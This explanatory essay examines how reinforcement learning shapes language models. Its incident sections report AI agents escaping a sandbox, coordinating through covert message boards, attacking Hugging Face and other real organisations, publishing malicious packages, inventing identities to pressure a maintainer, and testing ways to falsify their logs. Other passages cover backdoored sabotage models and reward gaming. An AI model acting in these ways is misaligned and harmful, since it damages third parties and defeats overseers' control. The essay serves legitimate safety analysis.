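Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes another way of reading activations, which it calls the Jacobian lens. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives the method. At each layer ℓ and each position *t* in the text, the network holds a vector *h*, which later layers update until the last one determines the next token. The lens measures how a small change in *h* would on average change the final vectors at that position and every later one, *t*′:

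*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

The average runs over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ, and then applying the network's usual last step for turning vectors into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. Across many contexts, the activation tends to make the model more likely to produce these words at some point. Anthropic uses the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that these words describe.

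Interventions show that the model uses the J-space. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency together, so several computations used the same representation. When the J-space's most active contents were removed throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts from a passage, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

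The J-space was already present in the pretrained model, but later training changed whose perspective it reflected. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger, "WARNING" appeared in the trained assistant's J-space while it was still processing the message. In the pretrained model, the word appeared only once the reply had begun. Later training changed when the model used the concept, which it had already learned in pretraining.

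The lens also picked up bad aims. In a model that researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, it showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests. In another, trained to exploit the biases of reward models, it showed "reward" and "bias". The second case is the most relevant to RL, because the model looks like the check-satisfier described earlier, with its aim readable in English. But researchers had trained both models to behave badly in known ways, which makes their aims easier to recognise than one that arose by accident.

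The lens can't settle whether language models have alien concepts, because it only returns words. Its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the network's activity. Much of the rest probably handles things like grammar and simple recall, which are not alien, but the lens would not show any unnamed concept there. The swaps do show that a good part of the model's multi-step reasoning passes through ordinary human words.

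### When the reasoning text drifts

Readers of a model's written reasoning depend on its words keeping their usual meanings, but outcome-based RL does not directly reward this. There are two mild examples of departures from ordinary language: DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and Sorokin and colleagues' reward-only Crafter agents kept repeating a marker.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows when wording should drift. Suppose a model reasons in plain English 999 times in 1,000 and in a private shorthand once. If both get the same reward, the ratio stays at 999 to 1. If the shorthand gets 0.05 more, perhaps because it is shorter and the developers subtract a little reward for each token, the result depends on the penalty weight β. With β = 0.2, the shorthand's odds relative to English rise by a factor of only 1.28. With β = 0.005, they rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about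 22,000, and shorthand outnumbers English by 22 to 1. Without a penalty, wording can also drift by chance, because the reward doesn't correct harmless oddities that happen to appear in successful answers.

Such drift may be only a change of style, like a mathematician's notes becoming terser, with the same concepts underneath. It may also be that the text is turning into a code whose words no longer mean what a reader takes them to mean. The repeated marker looks like a change of style, because it carried no information. DeepSeek's results leave room for the second view. Rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly reduced its performance, which suggests that mixing languages had been of some use to it.

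Odd wording is also an unreliable warning sign, since some of Golechha and colleagues' models reasoned about an honest solution in normal language and then submitted a hack. To test whether strange vocabulary is only style, one could rewrite a model's reasoning in plain language, let the model continue from there, and see whether accuracy falls. A drop would mean the original words carried information that the translation lost and that a monitor reading them as English would also miss.

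### Reuse or gradual bending

Reinforcement learning may reuse a pretrained network's existing concepts because this requires the least change. The network already has features for honesty, cheating, danger and success, and connections that act on them. Training can increase the reward by making one of these features slightly more or less active, whereas a new concept would need many coordinated changes before it increased the reward. Reward also acts only on what the policy samples, and a pretrained policy samples behaviour organised around concepts it already has. Shi and colleagues' shared features, the toxic persona and the J-space of the pretrained model all fit this account.

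RL could bend a human concept because nothing in the reward keeps the concept's meaning fixed. Suppose a feature is active in pretraining text when somebody has finished a job properly. In coding RL, the model earns reward for stopping when the tests pass. If flawed tests sometimes pass unfinished work, training could gradually make the feature active whenever the tests pass. The lens would still return the word "done", which would then mislead anyone who relied on it. AlphaZero is a mild parallel, because as it grew stronger, its later layers represented material in a way that matched Stockfish's definition less well.

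The evidence so far favours the view that RL reuses a pretrained model's concepts, but the methods are better at finding reuse than at finding concepts whose meaning has changed. Probes test for concepts that people supply, the Jacobian lens returns only words, and a dictionary built on a base model can describe only what was there before RL. To detect a changed concept, researchers would need to check whether a feature still responds to the same situations as it did before RL. They could collect examples of properly finished work and work that merely passes, then measure the "done" feature on both at intervals over a long run. Shi and colleagues used part of this design when they compared a model with its own base at five points in training, but their single pass through the data gave concepts far less time to shift than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would.

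## Incidents in simulators and on real networks

A network can affect the world only through the actions available to it, whatever concepts it has learned. AlphaGo Zero has 362 actions at each turn, and none lets it act on its opponent, its clock or the computer it runs on. A game lasts at most 722 moves, so there are up to 362⁷²², or about 10¹⁸⁴⁷, sequences of moves, and all of them affect only the board. More training finds better sequences, but it can't find one that acts on anything else.

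The number of actions an agent can choose from matters less than what those actions can affect. Like a game-playing agent, a language model chooses from a fixed list, its vocabulary of tokens. But if it has a shell, a program that runs typed commands, the computer carries out the commands the model writes. If that computer is connected to a network, the commands can also affect other people's machines.

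Access alone would be of little use to an untrained policy, which would almost never type a useful series of commands by chance. Pretraining on manuals, forum posts and accounts of break-ins teaches a model what servers and credentials (passwords and access keys) are for, so it has a reasonable chance of producing useful commands from the start.

An instrumental strategy is an action taken because it helps reach a further goal. AlphaGo Zero uses such strategies too, as when it gives up a few stones to win more territory later. The range of these strategies depends on what the agent's actions can affect and whether it is likely to try the steps involved.

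An agent's actions can also reach further than its designers expected. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002) in which an evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of forming an oscillator. The evolutionary process used no information about radio or computers but found the signals because the hardware could receive them, so an agent's ignorance is not a complete safeguard. A Go program is confined much more tightly than a physical circuit because its moves pass through software that accepts only legal ones.

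### Exploits of game simulators

Game agents often find flaws in their games without knowing that they are inside a program. The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, an example of a badly specified reward from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The intended goal was to finish the race quickly. The agent also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and the best policy under that reward was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly (DeepMind, 2020).

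The green blocks were a shaping reward, which designers add to guide an agent towards a distant goal. One kind of shaping reward avoids the problem. Let Φ(*s*) be a number that measures progress in state *s*, such as the distance covered along the course. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, a potential-based shaping reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F* = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

If the boat were rewarded only for changes in its position along the course, circling back to where it started would earn nothing, because the gains and losses would cancel. Instead, it was rewarded for hitting the same green blocks again on every lap, so it could keep earning reward by circling.

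An agent trained in *Back to Basics* (2018) discovered a bug in the arcade game Q\*bert. The paper used an evolution strategy, which makes copies of a network with random changes to the weights, plays the game with each copy, and builds the next network from the copies that scored best. One average score reported for Q\*bert is 263,242 points, while the next best is 12,775. The standard deviation of the higher score is 433,050, larger than the average, so the network probably triggered the bug in only some games.

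In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. They observed six phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt. Hiders learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. After the hiders began locking the ramps away, seekers learned to get on top of a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the floor, which nobody had planned for. The agents learned to use this loophole in the physics just as they had learned to use ramps.

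All of these agents found their exploits by trial and error, which works only if an early, crude version of the exploit already earns some reward. The boat collected reward block by block, and a seeker earned reward as soon as it saw a hider. If an exploit had needed ten correct steps before any reward, the agents would have been as unlikely to find it as a blank policy was to solve the ten-choice task.

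The simulators also limited the damage. The boat that got a misleading score could not edit the score file, and the seekers that rode a box could not contact another computer. These cases are therefore good evidence that reward reinforces unintended ways of earning it as readily as intended ones, but they don't show what an agent would do with wider access.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of its 898 tasks, the model is told about a weakness in a program and has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet.

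According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a shared service that supplied them with software packages. They reached the internet and found credentials that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

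METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' behaviour in more detail. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through the package service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

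The trouble began mostly with tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. As in the KL-penalised example, reward reinforces cheating most when a task has no honest solution. This never happens in Go, because every game has a winner.

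According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could have submitted correct ones. But after reading the benchmark's published description, they expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them if they had not used the specified weakness. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool this scorer.

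METR's explanation fits the record better, because many of the agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they had little use for a flag they could already calculate. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared, so submitting the calculated flag would have been enough. Hundreds of agents broke into a company's systems because of a check that did not exist, as we would expect from agents that try to satisfy a check but are wrong about what it is.

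The agents tried to fool the scorer in order to pass the test. They needed to know how the scorer worked, so they looked for records of earlier tests, which led them to Hugging Face. None of these steps requires an unusual goal. A Go program that reasoned backwards from a win in the same way would only arrive at another move.

Of 533 agents that were on the message board before the attack, over 90% joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. A passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

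### Real targets in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports on 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic's prompt had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

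The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It eventually recognised in all four that the company's system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. An internal research model also attacked a real company but stopped when it concluded that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

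The third model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early in its reasoning, it correctly noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It later wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address. Getting an email address seemed to require a phone number, so it tried and failed to obtain money to pay for one. It stopped trying after it found an email provider that required neither a phone number nor payment.

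Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

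| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Relevant instructions | Use only the specified weakness | This is a simulation with no internet access | Nothing that ruled out deceiving people or acting on the open internet |
| Obstacle in the task | Many tasks had no intended solution | Simulated target hard or impossible to reach in two of the three incidents | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
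| Count | About 700 agents in the attack, out of tens of thousands launched | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |

In all three columns, an obstacle blocked the intended route. Obstacles don't fully explain the incidents, because AISI reports that agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

### A drive for resources, a test score or faulty containment

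People have long worried that a capable AI would seek resources whatever its final goal, because money, access and computing power help with almost anything. Some of this behaviour looks similar. The agents collected credentials, gained administrator rights and, in one case, looked for money. But they seem to have wanted these things only for the task. Mythos 5 dropped its search for money once it had a free alternative. One of the main coordinators on the OpenAI agents' message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also host the test targets, and it appeared to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. (METR adds that this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

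Anthropic saw no evidence in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. These accounts suggest an agent that pursues a narrow result and will use a wide range of means to reach it. That is some reassurance about its goals but much less about its effects, since the owner of a compromised server loses as much whatever the agent's goal.

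The pursuit of a test score explains most, but not all, of what happened. Some OpenAI agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Many of these agents may have expected to fail anyway, because those that had already seen the calculated flag believed the scorer would fail them. Other agents used that belief to recruit them. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the improvised message boards grew out of that training. The cooperation may therefore be a habit that earned reward in other training rather than an attempt to maximise the test score.

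Agents' attempts to deceive were also mostly aimed at scoring well. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had tested ways to falsify those records, and whenever METR found agents giving a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer rather than human readers. In AISI's case, the agent deceived people, but AISI concluded that it did so to finish its challenge.

Anthropic argued that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to give the model the right aims. This is reasonable for the runs in which Claude believed it was in a simulation, because its task was to attack a fictional company and Anthropic had given it false information about where it was. The argument doesn't work as well for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally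 should have, whatever it believed.

Weak containment contributed to the OpenAI incident too. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the run could continue. After the agents' traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but within two days agents had found another way out.

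But containment only determines what an agent can reach. It doesn't explain why the agents tested the boundary, and OpenAI's agents were not misled about where the boundary was. A leaky boundary also doesn't make a policy dangerous by itself, since AlphaGo Zero would have played Go just as harmlessly on a computer with an open internet connection. The best explanation of what the agents tried is that they were narrowly pursuing a result and already knew how to break into systems, while faulty containment explains how far they got.

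The agents' setup also mattered a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's commercial products could reduce the rate of such compromises by a factor of more than 100. If the agents had a general drive for resources, changing their instructions and tools could largely suppress it. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and METR did not check this finding.

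### Base rates and the role of reward

None of the counts shows how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. AISI counted 10 runs in 122, about 8%, and Anthropic counted 6 in 141,006, about 0.004%, which is nearly 2,000 times lower. Much of that gap probably comes from what the two organisations counted. AISI gave every run open internet access and counted attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases where Claude got into a real organisation's systems, and many of its runs may never have offered a path to one.

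The AISI runs were also not independent of each other. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to one line of activity by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused, so the gap is weaker evidence of a difference between the models. The figure of over 90% for OpenAI's agents covers only agents already on the message board, at most a few per cent of those launched.

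All of these tests involved asking models to hack with reduced safeguards, often on tasks that were very hard or impossible. The behaviour is therefore probably more common in them than in ordinary work. But investigators count only the incidents that someone notices, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions themselves.

The records of the July attack are also hard to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR warns that these agents made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and might have been deceptive, since the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where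 it notes this. A LessWrong commenter criticised OpenAI for such restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as official accident investigators.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour came from reward training rather than pretraining. Pretraining must have contributed a good deal, because agents trained from scratch don't know what a credential is. The best evidence for the role of reward is OpenAI's review of its own training. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the internal model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious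 cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The sampling argument predicts such a rise, but a single training run can't show how much of it came from reward. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have succeeded more often at things it already tended to try. During part of its training, agents had an unintended message board and a path to the internet, so their opportunities changed as well as the policy.

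METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular RL runs. Investigators could test this by running copies of a model saved before and during RL on the same possible and impossible tasks in a sealed replica of the network, then comparing how often each copy looks for a way out. Outsiders can't currently do this with the model most responsible for the July attack because OpenAI has locked its weights away. METR never had the chance to query that model.

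## The growing share of reinforcement learning in training compute

The amount of reward training models receive matters if it can make them probe their surroundings more often, as seemed to happen in one of OpenAI's runs. Developers measure training in compute, counted in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. RL used to take up very little of it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most language models had until recently received about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. Some coding models now receive more post-training than pretraining.

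AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on games it played against itself. A language model that gets most of its training from reward is somewhat closer to that, so some behaviors of game agents might reappear in language models as the share of reinforcement learning grows.

### What developers have disclosed

In an unusually detailed breakdown, *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 chip hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 41,000 for DeepSeek-R1, and 5,000 for creating supervised fine-tuning examples. At $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes DeepSeek-AI's figure of 2.788 million chip hours for the full training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, so the reasoning models added about 5% to that.

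Outside estimates can be very inaccurate. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* put the cost of DeepSeek-R1's RL at about 20% of the cost of pretraining, four times what the company's own numbers imply. It also estimated that RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Those two models were first trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, so they benefited from RL on other models, which these percentages don't include.

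In July 2025 xAI announced that it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to train Grok 4 by RL "at pretraining scale", with over ten times the compute of earlier runs. A chart at the launch suggested that RL had used as much compute as pretraining. The newsletter Interconnects warned readers not to take the chart as precise, because its vertical axis had no labels. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates the whole run at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, based on company statements that it calls "often vague". If RL took half of those hours, it used over 800 times as much chip time as DeepSeek-AI reported for its reasoning models, on similar chips.

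Cursor, which makes software for programmers, reports the largest shares. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) states that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than before on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the compute for that model, released in May, went into "additional training and RL".

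If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in the same stages as Composer 2, the 85% covers both further pretraining and RL, and Cursor's announcement doesn't give the split. Both models start from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor first continued Kimi's pretraining on a large body of mostly code, and then began RL.

| Model | Stated amount | What the figure counts | Kind of figure |
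|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5% of the base model's training | Chip time for RL on two models, plus creating examples | Calculated from the company's numbers |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% of pretraining | Operations in the RL stage | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | About equal to pretraining | RL, with no numbers | Company's claim |
| Composer 1.5 | More than pretraining | All post-training | Company's claim |
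| Composer 2.5 | 85% of the total | RL and any other training after the open base model | Company's claim |

RL's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or operations. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips work at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL, where they spend much of their time generating text. At the middle of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in RL as in pretraining, so DeepSeek-R1's 5% of chip time would be about 2.5% of operations. All of these shares also leave out experiments, which, as the paper's title suggests, take up most of a developer's research compute.

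Most frontier developers do not publish the share of training compute they use for RL. OpenAI released a chart of o1's performance against its RL compute, but removed the numbers from the compute axis. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite using as much compute for RL as for pretraining but were probably close. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel, in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), described the laboratories as "laser focused" on scaling RL compute. These accounts agree that RL's share is growing, but nobody outside the companies can check how large it is.

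### Why the share rose so quickly

Early increases in RL compute added little to total training compute because RL started from almost nothing. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses *R* units, the total is 1 + *R* and the RL share is *R* / (1 + *R*). Raising *R* from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the total by only 9% and raises the RL share from 1% to 9%. Raising *R* from 1 to 10 is also a tenfold increase, but it multiplies the total by 5.5.

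RL's share of training compute can also rise while the amount of RL stays the same. In Epoch AI's illustration of the choice OpenAI faced, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well overall as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of newer, reasoning-based post-training. Post-training's share rises from 1% to 9% because pretraining is smaller.

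Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argues that this cheap growth is nearly over. It compares two charts from the launch of o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%, while giving it 100 times as much RL raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the first gain. A later chart for o3 showed a similar slope, with 10,000 times as much RL raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

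Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin because Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts with missing numbers. A better algorithm can also change the slope. In one study Epoch AI cites, a newer RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, the type of update DeepSeek-AI used, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI adds that much of the effort since o3 has gone into new subjects rather than further progress in mathematics and coding.

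Both sides could be right about the share. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, it can't keep growing tenfold every few months, because the total compute budget would have to grow with it. But a company that starts from another developer's pretrained model, as Cursor did, can use a much larger share of its own compute for RL. The strongest tests of what heavy RL does to a language model may therefore come from specialised products rather than the largest general ones.

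### One bit per episode

Ord makes his other argument, about how much a model can learn from a given amount of RL, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

In pretraining, a model predicts each token and is then updated using the token that actually came next. Picking one of 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens takes about 16 bits of information (2¹⁶ is 65,536), so that is the most a model can learn from one token at the start of training. Each token provides less new information as the model's predictions improve, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. He checks this against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage. It trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so it could store about 3 bits from each.

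In outcome-based RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it passed. If it passes with probability *p*, the result carries

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when the model passes half the time. At a 10% pass rate the result carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08, because failure was nearly certain anyway. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an episode in the first generation of reasoning models, and a million for tasks that take a person an hour or two.

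| Tokens in the episode | Most information per token from the reward | Pretraining, at 3 bits per token, offers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times as much |

So RL should be a very slow way to learn, yet models improved dramatically once developers began using it on reasoning. Ord's best guess is that RL teaches a narrow range of things in great depth. He points to DeepMind's early agents, which reached superhuman scores on single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, so a model that scored better on one test was usually better at other tasks too. He expects that link to weaken as RL makes up more of the training, and new models to show fewer unexpected abilities.

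He adds three caveats. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn less in either kind of training. A developer can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since it is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training, each marked pass or fail, so the marks carried at most 5.3 million bits of information, which is less than a megabyte. GPT-4's pretraining provided over five million times as much, by Ord's estimate. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold during this training. A model needs very little information to choose among things it can already do, since ten bits are enough to pick out one behaviour in a thousand. This fits the evidence that RL on pretrained models mostly makes existing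 abilities reliable, and Ord's expectation that the gains will be narrow.

But a system can learn a lot from few bits of reward. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run, so the results carried at most 4.9 million bits, about as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of strategy and ended up stronger than any human player. It needed little information from outside because it learned mostly by imitating its own search, which could work from the exact rules.

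Ord's ceiling also counts only the information in the reward. Suppose a coding agent runs a command that fails because an option has been renamed, and the error message includes the new name. The agent tries the new name and passes the test. Training then makes that name more likely in similar situations, but the name came from the error message, not the reward. The real limit for agents that use tools is therefore higher than one bit per episode, though nobody has worked out how much higher.

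### Whether the gains spread

The Atari and Go comparison conflates the worry that RL improves only the subjects it trains on with the worry that it degrades abilities the model already had. A Go network that can't play noughts and crosses is an example of neither, since it had no other abilities to extend or lose.

The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base model, using DeepSeek-AI's tests across a wide range of subjects. All figures are percentages except the rating.

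| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, competition programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| FRAMES, questions about long documents | 73.3 | 82.5 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-SimpleQA, obscure facts in Chinese | 68.0 | 63.7 |
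| IF-Eval, following instructions about format | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The model improved most on the kinds of problem used most in RL training. It improved much less on real software repair than on competition programming, and DeepSeek-AI attributed its weaker engineering results to having very little RL data of that kind. Scores in most other subjects also rose. Scores fell on two tests, including the one on following instructions, which the company nonetheless describes as a strength of the new model.

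The comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is fair evidence against a broad loss of ability when RL uses 5% of compute. It is weaker evidence about the effect of RL itself, because DeepSeek-R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning and training on preference rewards, and DeepSeek-V3 had its own post-training. The experiments with GlyphBench's text games and Super Mario Land better isolate the effect of RL, but they are smaller, and neither run was long enough to resemble a model that uses most of its training compute for RL.

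Developers can also train on a wider range of tasks. xAI reports that it expanded Grok 4's checkable data from mainly mathematics and coding to "many more domains". AdA's skill widened when DeepMind gave it more varied tasks, so the early Atari agents were narrow partly because they were trained on one game. But developers can only reward what they can check, and AdA's skill never extended past the kinds of game its simulator could generate.

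Cursor reports that, on coding tasks left out of training, Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout RL. Yue and colleagues had found that the best score over several attempts tends to fall behind the base model's. The findings don't contradict each other, because Cursor trained on far more realistic tasks and at much larger scale. But Cursor tested only coding, and it describes Composer 2 as specialising entirely in coding.

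The missing experiment would compare two copies of a model, one given a long RL run and the other given more pretraining with the same amount of compute. Both would be tested regularly on subjects that the RL tasks leave out, such as history, translation and ordinary advice. Ord predicts that the copy with more pretraining would improve more evenly. Any large developer could run this comparison, and several probably have the data already.

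### Longer training and the assistant's character

The persona selection model assumes that language models learn their characters in pretraining, so the theory could weaken as pretraining's share of training compute shrinks. Anthropic raises this as an open question. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the company worries that longer and more intensive post-training will make models less persona-like. It is also unsure whether post-training already gives models goals separate from those of the character they play.

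*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how that might happen. Its fictional developer succeeds in training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, but heavy reward training on long tasks then distorts the model's character. The model stops counting convenient phrases as lies and starts to accept dishonesty where a task seems to need it. It also picks up useful habits such as gathering resources and flattering people, at first as ways of being helpful. Working out each time how a habit serves helpfulness uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes that step and leaves the habits as goals in themselves.

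In an online discussion of the persona theory, a co-author of the scenario explained that in the story the assistant itself changes until "persona" becomes a misleading word for it, rather than a separate agent forming behind it. One of the theory's proposers compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which have become very different from their common ancestor and from each other. If that is right, checking whether a model still sounds like its old character would reveal little, because the meaning of its words has changed.

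The scenario is a forecast, not evidence, but the formula for KL-penalised training shows how small pressures could add up over a long run. Suppose a bad habit appears in 1% of a model's answers and earns on average 0.01 more reward than the alternative, perhaps because it occasionally passes a check it should fail. With β = 0.2, training to the optimum against one reference copy multiplies the habit's odds by e⁰·⁰⁵, or about 1.05. DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference copy every 400 steps, so 10,400 steps contain 26 such stages. By the end, the odds have risen 3.7-fold and the habit appears in 3.6% of answers. In a run ten times as long, the odds rise about 440,000-fold and almost every answer contains the habit.

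Real training stops short of the optimum at each stage, and developers can penalise a habit once they notice it. The calculation is still a reason for caution about reassuring results from short runs, such as Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that models could learn many hacks without much change in character. Højmark and colleagues' test of o3 was less reassuring, because the model's honesty came to depend, over the course of its RL, on what it believed the grader wanted.

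Some behaviour appears late in training. DeepSeek-AI counted words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, and together they became five to seven times as common over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent in bursts after step 8,000. The first 7,000 steps gave little reason to expect that increase.

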